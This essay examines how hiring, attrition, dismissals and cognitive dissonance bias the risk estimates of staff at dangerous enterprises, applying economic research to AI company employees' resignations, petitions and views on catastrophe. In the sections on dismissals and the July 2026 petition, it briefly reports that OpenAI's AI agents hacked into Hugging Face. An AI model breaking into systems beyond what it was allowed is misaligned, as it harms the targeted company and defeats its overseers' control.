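Economists have long argued that employers must pay more to fill unpleasant jobs. Adam Smith used the idea to explain the high earnings of opera singers, whose profession was then disreputable. The extra pay for dangerous jobs can be used to put a price on risk. If workers each receive an extra $1,000 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, and Viscusi is known for estimating this value from wages.

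In *Risk without reward*, a report for the think tank Economic Policy Institute, the economist Peter Dorman and Les Boden dispute the wage premium for dangerous work. They reject the claim that higher wages fully compensate workers for danger, which some economists and legal theorists have used to argue that little safety regulation is necessary. Hersch and Viscusi's results don't support full compensation for everyone either, since they found no premium for smokers who didn't wear seatbelts.

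In a blog post also called *Risk without reward* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the most dangerous jobs pay very little and that well-paid jobs are usually safe. A simple comparison of pay and risk therefore suggests that danger lowers wages. To find higher pay for danger, researchers have to adjust for other differences between workers and jobs, and Gelman worries that they can choose the adjustments that produce the answer they want.

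Sorting could explain why the simple comparison misleads. Workers with valuable skills can get jobs that are both safer and better paid, which hides any extra pay a particular worker would demand for accepting more danger. When DeLeire and Timmins corrected for this sorting, their estimates of the value of a statistical life were three to four times those from traditional methods. This supports Viscusi's view that workers want compensation for danger. It also gives Dorman's side a reason for caution, because it is hard to rely on an estimate that can triple or quadruple when the method changes.

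A wage premium is weak evidence of how dangerous the staff think their work is, because employers have to pay enough to attract the last person they need, who may be much more worried than the rest. The absence of a premium is just as ambiguous, since workers may see little danger, not mind it, or have no better offer.

Higher pay can make a staff's beliefs more representative at the time of hiring. In the joining model, suppose higher pay persuades people to join if they put the risk below 25%, instead of below 10%. The share of the pool that joins rises from 50% to 82%, and the joiners' average risk estimate rises from 4% to 7%. But receiving a salary may also change what people believe, so a well-paid staff isn't necessarily less biased overall.

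### Who was offered the work and refused?

In the gun-donation experiment, one participant left on moral grounds, giving up substantial earnings despite knowing that this would not change the final donations. The researchers replaced the participant with an assistant told to refuse the disputed job in every round, and kept those refusals in the data to prevent selection bias. A company's staff survey includes no such replacements for people who turned the company down.

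A board can get the opinions of some people who chose not to join by asking for a list of recent job offers and the people who declined them. It should find out how many declined because of safety and how many because of salary or location. An independent surveyor could then ask those who declined and those who accepted to estimate the probability of the same defined disaster, ideally before the new employees start work. If the two groups give similar answers, sorting at the offer stage has probably had little effect on the average view among new employees. If only one in ten declined over safety, then under the model, the effect on that average is probably small even if those who declined for that reason were very worried.

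A survey of people who declined offers will still miss anyone who was too worried to apply, and that group may be much larger. The surveyor could reach them by asking the same question of graduates of the programs the company recruits from, including those who went to work on something else.

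## Who leaves, and what that does to the average opinion

Some people take a job at a hazardous enterprise and grow worried once they are there. Others arrive worried and leave sooner than their colleagues. How much their departures lower the staff's average risk estimate depends on how much sooner they leave and who replaces them.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organizations come to employ similar people through three steps, which he called attraction, selection and attrition. As Temple University (2018) describes the model, job seekers judge, consciously or not, how well an employer matches their personality, and apply where the match looks good. Managers then hire the applicants who seem to fit. Finally, employees who don't fit tend to leave, so those who remain are more alike than the group that was hired.

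Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the model on about 13,000 managers from 142 US organizations. The managers' personalities differed between organizations, as the model predicts, even after the researchers controlled for industry. But a single comparison can't separate the effects of attrition from those of hiring or colleagues' influence on one another. In a sample this large, even small differences can be statistically significant. The study also measured personality, which may have little to do with what someone thinks of a reactor or an AI model.

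*Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, 1998) examined personality and intentions to quit among 681 people at five organizations. The personality differences between people who meant to leave and people who meant to stay depended on the organization and the occupation. People who intend to quit may not do so, however, so this is only indirect evidence about who leaves.

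Professions may also produce similar people. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues compared 6,582 people in eight occupations and found similar personalities within occupations as well as within organizations. A company that replaces departing engineers with engineers from a rival may therefore get less variety than it expects.

### The arithmetic of attrition

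Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, of whom 300 are worried about its technology. Each year, 30% of the worried people quit, compared with 10% of the others. After three years, 103 worried people and 510 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 17%.

The calculation is simpler in odds. If the worried quit at a yearly rate q_w and everyone else at q_u, then after t years

odds of being worried = starting odds × ((1 − q_w)/(1 − q_u))^t

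The starting odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43, and each year multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The change in the odds depends only on the ratio of the two retention rates, so a company where everyone leaves quickly will keep the same mix of opinion if the worried and the unworried leave equally fast.

The people who left have the opposite bias. Over the three years, 197 worried people and 190 others quit, so 51% of the leavers were worried. A journalist who interviewed only former employees would find a share of worried people about three times as high as a board that surveyed only current employees. Neither would get the correct figure for everyone the company hired, which is 30%.

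The effect on the average estimate is smaller. If the worried put the risk of disaster at 20% and the others put it at 2%, averaging their estimates in log-odds gives about 4.1% at the start and 3.0% after three years. This shift of about 0.33 in log-odds is roughly a third of the shift that self-selection caused in the earlier joining model when half the pool refused to join. Attrition would need a bigger difference in quit rates, or more time, to have as much effect.

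New hiring changes the result, sometimes a great deal:

| Hiring policy | Share of new hires who are worried | Worried share of staff after three years | Worried share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiring | – | 17% | Approaches 0% |
| Replace everyone who leaves | 10% | 13% | 4% |
| Replace everyone who leaves | 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Replace everyone who leaves | 50% | 28% | 25% |
| Double the staff every year | 30% | 27% | 27% |

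Replacing leavers with people like the original cohort slows the decline in the worried share but doesn't stop it. Worried employees stay for 3.3 years on average and unworried ones for ten, so the unworried share grows. To keep the worried share at 30%, the company would have to fill 56% of its vacancies with worried people, because they would make up 56% of those who leave each year.

In a company that doubles every year, most of the staff are new, and attrition has had little time to change the mix of opinions among them. The average opinion therefore depends much more on who was hired than on who left. A board at such a company should worry first about who joins, though it should look harder at departures if the company is old and stable.

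### Quitting after learning of a hazard

Unlike the people in this example, real workers often learn about a job's dangers by doing it. They may accept the job when they only partly understand those dangers, then quit if the pay no longer seems worth the risk. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) describes this pattern among workers in high-risk jobs.

Learning about a job's risks may account for a lot of turnover. Viscusi's 1991 *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* attributed one-third of manufacturing quits to workers who learned about the risks and found the pay insufficient. His later article *Job Safety* cites survey results that put the share at more than one-third. However, reasons for quitting are hard to determine. Someone who leaves a dangerous job may have known about the danger from the beginning and just found a better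 offer.

Viscusi and Moore (1991) model this kind of learning in *Worker Learning and Compensating Differentials*. A worker chooses between a safe job and a risky one without knowing exactly how dangerous the risky one is. The worker raises their estimate of the danger after an injury and lowers it after a period without one. Their best policy is to stay after a period without an injury, but an injury may justify quitting. Workers who are about to quit should therefore see more danger than the colleagues who stay.

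A numerical example shows how misleading the stayers' opinion can be. Suppose new workers estimate the chance of injury at 10% a year, as firmly as if they had seen one injury in ten years of work. A worker's estimate falls to 1 in 11 after one year without injury, and to 1 in 13, or 7.7%, after three. An injury in the first year would raise it to 2 in 11, or 18%, but anyone who is injured quits, so the stayers' average leaves out these higher estimates.

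If these workers learn only from their own injuries, everyone still there after three years will put the risk at 7.7%, whether the true rate is 5% or 30%. Counting the people who quit would help distinguish the two rates, because about 14% of the original workers would have left at 5% and 66% at 30%.

Workers also learn from their colleagues' injuries, as Viscusi and Moore acknowledge, and that should make the estimates of those who stay more accurate. This learning helps much less with a catastrophe that has never happened, because every employee has seen only years without one.

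To test the model, Viscusi and Moore followed 857 American workers in the early 1980s and matched them to workplace death records by state and industry. They predicted that experienced workers would understand the risks better than new ones and so would give up more pay in return for better injury benefits. The workers' decisions to quit fitted this prediction. But the researchers had no data on what these workers believed about their own risk, so they had to infer from the decisions to quit that workers had learned about it.

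Chikitani (2021), in *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, found clearer evidence in Brazilian employment records. He studied workers who had lost a colleague in the same occupation and establishment to an accident at work. Any death brings grief and disruption, so he compared these workers with people whose colleague had died for reasons unrelated to the job. Deaths at work raised the chance that a surviving colleague would quit that year by 1.29 percentage points, or 16%.

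Only the newer workers quit more often. Chikitani found no increase among those with at least three years in the job. His tentative explanation is that experienced workers already knew the danger, so they learned little from one more death. Another possibility is that the workers who minded danger most had already left, though Chikitani thinks the pattern of wages is evidence against this. Similarly, a board that sees its veterans stay calm after an accident can't easily tell whether they understand the risk well or are simply the people it never bothered.

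Chikitani also tried to measure the effect of optimists being more likely to take hazardous jobs. He estimated the value of a statistical life in Brazil at $1.10 million when he allowed for this, compared with $0.73 million when he assumed that workers knew the true risk. If he is right, ignoring workers' optimism understates the value they put on their own safety by about a third.

### Leaving or speaking up

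Worried employees can quit, or they can stay and try to change the organization. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to an organization's decline exit and voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to stay and complain. Hirschman was concerned that exit could weaken voice, because those who care most about quality may be the first to leave.

When worried employees leave (exit), a staff survey no longer includes their answers. If they stay and object (voice), their answers are still included, and they may persuade colleagues to raise their own estimates of the risk. Those who stay but keep quiet still count in an anonymous survey, but managers who rely on meetings won't hear their opinions.

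*Worker Responses to Occupational Risk of Cancer* (Robinson, 1990) studied 1,837 young American workers, 22% of whom reported a high level of exposure to unhealthy conditions. Those workers were 3.4 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar workers to quit over the next two years, and 11.8 points more likely to say they would vote for a union. Saying how one would vote is much easier than giving up a job, so these figures don't prove that workers prefer speaking up to quitting. They do suggest that many workers who see a hazard stay where they are.

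Robinson's figure also makes the earlier example look extreme. Suppose 10% of the unworried quit each year, and the worried are 3.4 percentage points more likely to have quit after two years. The worried share of a cohort then falls only from 30% to about 29% over three years. Engineers who fear they are helping to cause a catastrophe might quit much faster than factory workers who fear for their lungs, but we would need to measure their quit rates to know.

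### Departures from AI companies

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety.

The same month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. The agreement forbade them even to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company's governance team that spring, refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the agreement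 never to criticize it.

Those terms make the earlier silence of OpenAI's former employees hard to interpret. They might have had no serious concerns when they left, or had concerns and signed anyway. Those with the most shares also had the most to lose, and they were probably the early and senior employees with the most to tell.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His posts, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives," reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

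But in Coxon's view, Anthropic's staff understood the risks and felt locked in a race, whereas OpenAI's had not fully absorbed what was at stake (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Two Anthropic employees who stayed supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

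If Coxon was right about Anthropic, his departure barely changed the average risk estimate there, because many of those who stayed thought the danger was as large as he did. They disagreed with him about whether to continue the work despite it. Departures like his would leave a staff more willing to accept risk but no less worried, and a survey of probability estimates alone would not show the change.

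The other employee, Samuel Marks, wrote in a personal capacity about AI developers in general that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Attrition alone would tend to make long-serving employees less concerned as a group, because the worried ones have had the most time to quit. But Marks was giving his impression, and senior employees haven't always been there long. They may also have joined when a larger share of recruits were worried, or have seen evidence that junior staff have not.

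People who leave one AI company often go to another. Anthropic's founders, for example, quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. A move like that shifts worried people from one company's survey to another's without changing the industry average. But a regulator who surveyed only the company they left would get a lower estimate of risk than before.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants. He called his former colleagues smart and hardworking, but thought the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection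 that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures," which grow as the systems become more capable.

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. If so, most of the staff had arrived more recently, and OpenAI looks more like the fast-growing company in the last row of the table than a closed cohort. Its average opinion would then depend mainly on whom it hired. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that translates parts of the essay, Robinson could not recall meeting a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

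### Three dismissals and two accounts

Employers also decide who leaves. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

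The researchers replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

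OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It said that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It gave no further detail about what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

If the three were more worried about risk than their colleagues, their dismissal slightly lowered the average level of worry inside OpenAI, whatever the reason for it. The larger effect could be on those who stayed. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who believe that colleagues lost their jobs for raising concerns may speak up less, even if that belief is wrong. Managers would then hear fewer warnings, even though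 employees' private estimates of the risk had not changed.

### What public resignations can prove

None of these cases shows that worried people leave AI companies faster than others do. That would require quit rates for both groups.

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, 1,500 of whom are worried about risk, and five of the worried employees publish warnings as they leave during a year. If worried employees quit at 10%, the same rate as everyone else, 150 of them left and one in 30 spoke out. If they quit at 30%, 450 left and one in 90 spoke out. The five warnings are consistent with both rates, but at the lower rate attrition has no effect on average opinion.

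The resignations that become public are also a selected sample. An engineer who leaves for a better salary has no reason to write an essay about it, and few newspapers would publish one. Among worried employees, those who speak out are more likely to have savings, a reputation and no plans to work in the industry again. Many worried employees never resign. Nolan mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow AI development.

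A board learns more by treating someone like Robinson as a witness than as one data point in a survey. He worked on OpenAI's safety reporting, so his description of how the company operates deserves attention even if his opinion is unusual. That description is much more useful to a board than the fact that he was worried and left, because the board can check it against documents and ask his former colleagues about it.

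### What to collect

The most useful missing data are the risk estimates of the people who left. The surveyor who questions new employees before they start could ask them the same question again every year and when they leave. Combining each leaver's last answer with the answers of current staff gives the average for everyone who has worked there. In the cohort example, this recovers the original 30%.

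Repeated answers would also distinguish people who were always worried from people who became worried on the job. When people who were always worried leave, the average changes, but their leaving reveals nothing new about the technology. But if several people's estimates rose sharply in the year before they quit, they may have learned something, and the board should find out what.

The company should then report quit rates by team, keeping resignations, dismissals and internal transfers separate. A safety researcher who moves to a product team has left the safety team but not the company. Small teams need several years of data. In a team of ten where each person has a 10% chance of leaving each year, three or more will leave by chance in about 7% of years, so a company with twenty such teams should expect this in at least one of them in most years.

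Finally, a board needs the terms of the exit agreements. It should ask whether they forbid criticism, whether they forbid revealing that the agreement exists, and how much money a person loses by refusing to sign. It should also ask how many people refused, and whether those who signed may still talk to regulators and outside evaluators. Legal protections for people who speak up can override some of these terms, but a leaver who doesn't know that may stay silent. If people had to sign to keep shares they had already earned, the board should count a leaver's silence as a missing answer.

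## Worried people who join and stay: the AI companies

Several leaders of AI companies give high estimates of the danger, so worried people do not always avoid hazardous technologies or soon leave them. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in 2025, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in September 2026. That month Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term."

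Amodei's odds are about six times those implied by AI researchers' median estimate of 5% (a difference of 1.8 in log-odds), though "really, really badly" may include outcomes well short of extinction. At least in public, these executives are not more confident than researchers, although MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests they would be, as NASA's managers were.

Their worry is not new either. As Lawfare pointed out, OpenAI has said since its founding that its goal of building AI at least as smart as people is risky. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

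Leaders' public estimates could be biased in either direction. Some people dismissed Hubinger's estimate as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company, said executives soften their wording for the press and express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He left two months before his equity would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), so he had no shares to promote. He is only one witness, but a regulator could test his claim by asking executives for confidential estimates and comparing them with their public ones.

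### A petition that employers approved

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Their only request was for the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

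The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list that evening and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

| Employer | First-day signatories | Approximate share of staff | Employer's early response |
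|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No official comment |
| Meta | 62 | Not available | Chief executive objected |

Andrew Trask calculated the shares, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask divided slightly later signature counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn, so his figures are rough. His headcount for Google appears to cover only its AI division, DeepMind, but people elsewhere in Google also signed, so 1.9% is probably too high for DeepMind. At all three companies, about 90% or more of the staff had not signed by that evening.

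Signing *Pacing the Frontier* would be stronger evidence of people's beliefs if it had required a sacrifice. Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive, who had signed it too. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By contrast, the current and former AI company employees who published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024 were criticizing the companies.

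Meta employees who signed were disagreeing with their boss. Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralizing regulation was itself more dangerous, but Meta's chief scientist signed anyway, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). A named signature from Meta is therefore probably stronger evidence of worry than one from Anthropic. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence still, because he gave up little when he signed in July but lost his equity when he quit in September.

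People could also sign without thinking that catastrophe was likely. Mowshowitz praised the statement for leaving out the full extent of the existential threat, which let people with different views of the risk support it. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion," while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely.

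We also can't work out from the signatures how many employees are worried. If 5% of Anthropic's unworried staff signed, its overall signing rate of 9.8% could mean that a tenth of the staff is worried and about half of them signed, or that half is worried and about 15% of them signed.

### The argument from a worse rival

Worried people often stay because they believe a less careful company would take their employer's place. Coxon said this was the theory at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who still works there, said AI developers keep going partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported.

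This belief changes how self-selection works. A researcher choosing an employer may care less about the total risk than about how the company affects it:

company's effect = P(catastrophe if it continues) − P(catastrophe if it stops)

Someone who puts the first probability at 25% and the second at 27% thinks the company lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That person can happily join the company while fearing AI more than most outsiders do.

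In a version of the earlier joining model, everyone in the pool puts the total risk at 25% but disagrees about how the company affects it. Their estimates of that effect are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and only those who think the company lowers the risk join. On average, the joiners believe it lowers the risk by 1.6 points, while those who stay away believe it raises the risk by the same amount. Because both groups still put the total at 25%, a board that asked only about the total would find no gap and might conclude that self-selection had not biased the staff.

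The evidence that this happens at AI companies comes from testimony rather than a survey, and some worried employees reject the argument. Swante Scholz of Google wrote beside his signature that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

Employees can reason the same way about their own jobs. In Kovarik's *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, a company can choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a guaranteed loss of 20% of its market share. If it cares only about money, it will take the gamble, because bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for its finances. Every employee might prefer to lose the market share, but the company can replace anyone who refuses to help with someone who will. Kovarik adds that refusing still has some effect, because a replacement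 takes time to find and will probably be less skilled.

### When every company believes it

The argument can be sound for a particular company. Suppose a careless company, alone, would build a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company, whose system would carry a 10% risk, then enters the race with an even chance of finishing first. The total risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies cut corners, adding 6 percentage points to the risk from each system, the total rises to 21%, so the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely by competing, even though its own system is still safer than its rival's.

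The company's staff therefore need to show that it is more careful and that its presence doesn't speed up the race too much. They might point to safety measures rivals copied or laws the company helped to pass. They would have to weigh these against any investment or talent it attracted to the race.

A commenter on Kovarik's essay found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. If a departing company's place went to its rivals in equal shares, these people could not all be right, because each company would have to be more careful than the average of the others. But if the least careful company always took over, everyone except that company's own staff could be right.

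Staff may sincerely but wrongly believe that their company is safer than its rivals. Van den Steen's model suggests that a researcher choosing between employers will tend to pick one whose carefulness she overestimates. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job. It is therefore weak evidence that the company is safer. Costly precautions that its rivals haven't taken would be better evidence.

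Even if each company is right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, the companies together may be causing all of the risk. Suppose there are four, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% as long as at least one continues. If only one stops, the risk stays at 25%, so each can truthfully say that it adds nothing. A regulator who added up their separate effects would get zero, even though the risk would fall from 25% to zero if all four stopped. This is why *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort instead of asking its signatories' employers to slow down alone.

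### An account from inside OpenAI

In a series of comments under Kovarik's essay, an OpenAI employee describes a workforce much closer to the simple story. The employee says that "selective hiring is very real" and that many people who worry about existential risk refuse to join, while those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. According to the employee, the vast majority of those who remain do not take existential risk seriously, and perhaps most do not really take human-level AI seriously either. Some justify their work by saying that someone else or another company would do it anyway.

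Most employees, in this account, have no strong view because their job is just a job. The writer compares them to Amazon employees, who probably don't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. People care about their pay, their families and whether their coworkers are pleasant, and they seldom settle deep disagreements with those coworkers.

Nearly a year before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, the writer doubted that the company kept people calm by hiding information from them, and said that it didn't really fire people for caring about existential risk, with one complicated possible exception. The writer thought incentives mattered more, since safety work got much more support if it also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current model.

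Another participant in the thread thanks "leogao" for the comments. That is the username of Leo Gao, who later signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote of a deadly race. The comments therefore come from a worried employee who stayed and was willing to criticize a current employer under a recognizable name. But Gao presented these observations as a guess, and someone so alarmed might mistake a colleague's mild concern for indifference. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there, so Gao can have known only a fraction of the staff.

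Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake supports Gao's account. But Coxon, like Gao, is a worried person describing less worried colleagues. Gao wrote in November 2025, and the Hugging Face attack the following July may have changed some minds.

If Gao is right, many insiders have no settled estimate of the risk, a possibility the joining model leaves out. These people will still give a number when a survey requires one, and if they are the majority, their answers will largely determine the median. The simple story could then be broadly right about OpenAI's ordinary staff and wrong about its leaders. The story fits Anthropic less well. One anonymous signatory there wrote that people inside AI companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

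### Asking about total risk and the company's effect

A board should ask insiders about the total risk and about their own organization's effect on it separately. After defining the disaster and setting a date, it can put three questions to each person:

1. What is the probability of this disaster?
2. What would it be if your organization stopped this work today and the others continued?
3. What would it be if every organization stopped?

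Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the risk that the person thinks the organization adds. This will be negative for anyone who believes a worse rival would take its place. Subtracting the third answer from the first gives the risk from all the organizations combined. The board should let people answer "no view" and report how many do, so that guesses from people who have never considered the matter aren't mistaken for expert opinion.

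The board should also ask people who work elsewhere about the same organization. If a company's staff think it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, while people at rival companies think it raises the risk by 1, the two groups are 3 points apart even if they agree on the total risk. Employees of rivals have their own reasons to think badly of a competitor, so the board should ask outsiders too.

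## What a dangerous job does to a worker's beliefs about safety

Hiring and departures can lower a staff's average risk estimate without changing anyone's mind. A dangerous job may also change workers' beliefs about its risks. In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled workers who know about the danger when they take the job and later persuade themselves that it is small, because living in fear is unpleasant.

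### How the model works

Akerlof and Dickens assume that some beliefs are more pleasant than others, that people have some control over what they believe, and that a belief lasts once chosen. A worker can change her mind indirectly, by skipping the safety bulletins and having lunch with colleagues who laugh at them.

Suppose a worker takes a job knowing it carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost her $100,000. She settles on a belief about the risk and lives with the fear that belief brings. Later, equipment that would prevent the accident becomes available for $2,000. She decides whether to buy it using the belief she settled on, not the 5% she started with.

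At that point she will buy if the accident's cost, multiplied by the risk she believes in, is at least $2,000. The lowest belief at which she buys is therefore 2,000/100,000, or 2%. Fear rises in proportion to belief, so believing in a 2% risk brings two-fifths of the fear that the true 5% would. When she settles on a belief, she is in effect choosing between two plans:

cost of buying = price of equipment + cost of full fear × (2%/5%)

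cost of denial = 5% × $100,000 = $5,000

Denial means believing that the risk is zero. She feels no fear and buys no equipment, but she still faces the accident. Which plan is cheaper depends on how unpleasant she finds fear:

| Cost of full fear | Cost of buying | Cost of denial | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,000 + $2,000 = $4,000 | $5,000 | Buys |
| $10,000 | $2,000 + $4,000 = $6,000 | $5,000 | Denies the danger |

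The plans cost the same when full fear costs $7,500. Above that amount, the more frightening she finds the job, the more she gains from deciding it is safe.

The worker underestimates the danger whether or not she plans to buy safety equipment. Even if she does plan to buy it, believing the true figure of 5% would add to her fear without changing her decision, so she settles on 2%. That understates the odds by a factor of about 2.6. Even if the whole crew wears the equipment, a manager can't conclude that they would estimate the risk accurately.

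A post on Econlib describes the people in this model as fully rational agents who deliberately choose to be irrational. This is odd because the worker has to know the true risk to choose the best belief, and then forget it. She also must not infer from the sale of safety equipment that the job is dangerous. Real workers may drift toward comfortable beliefs without calculating anything. If so, the model describes what they gain from those beliefs but not how they form them.

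The model also assumes that higher wages attract workers to the dangerous job. A blog post, *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), repeats Peter Dorman's objection to that idea. But someone who took a dangerous job because nothing else was available has just as much reason to suppress the fear, so the central mechanism could still work without a wage premium.

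### The case for safety rules

If the government requires everyone in the job to wear the equipment, the worker no longer needs a frightening belief to make her buy it. She can choose a belief that causes her no fear and pay only the $2,000. This leaves her $3,000 better off than denial would, and $2,000 better off than buying voluntarily would when full fear costs $5,000.

Employers can gain too. The workers in the model foresee all this before they join, so a job that will leave them in denial has to pay an extra $5,000. With the rule, an extra $2,000 is enough. Akerlof and Dickens therefore concluded that safety legislation could correct a market failure, even though the workers knew the risk when they signed up.

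In their report for the Economic Policy Institute, Dorman and Les Boden instead defend regulation on the grounds that employers have more power than workers and that workers lack information about the hazards. A rule protects both workers who merely lack information and workers in denial. A clear warning could also help uninformed workers a lot, but those in denial may avoid reading it.

*Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an article from the free-market think tank FEE, objects that Akerlof and Dickens overlooked legislators and officials, who are also subject to dissonance and can stir up or calm the public's fears to suit themselves. This is a fair warning about any regulator who has approved a technology and would be uncomfortable discovering that it was unsafe, but it doesn't show that workers judge their own danger accurately.

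For an engineer whose technology endangers mostly strangers, the equivalent of safety equipment might be another month of testing. Denial harms her only through the part of the loss that she would bear or care about. If that part is small, even mild fear is enough to make denial the better option for her.

### What workers in dangerous jobs believe

Workers notice large differences in danger. Viscusi's encyclopedia article on Econlib describes a survey of 496 workers. In industries with five or fewer disabling injuries per million hours worked, such as the manufacture of women's outerwear, 24% called their jobs dangerous. In the most hazardous industries, all the workers surveyed did.

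So outright denial, where workers believe their risk is zero, can't be common in those industries, but milder denial could be. A logger who thinks his risk is half what it really is will still say that logging is dangerous, and if everyone underestimates their risk by half, the ranking of industries stays the same.

Singleton, in *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, a Syracuse University working paper, compared actual death rates with workers' reports of whether their jobs exposed them to death. He found almost no relation between the two among workers without a high school diploma, as one would expect if people in the more dangerous occupations underestimated the risk. The relation was strongest among more educated workers when the danger came from harmful substances.

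That appears to conflict with Akerlof and Dickens's paper, which *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) cites for the observation that well-educated people working with hazardous chemicals significantly underestimate the danger. Both findings could be true, since educated workers might rank chemical jobs correctly while underestimating the risk of each. But differences in information seem to explain Singleton's pattern at least as well as differences in denial. Less educated workers may also have fewer other jobs available, which would give them more reason to stop worrying about the one they have.

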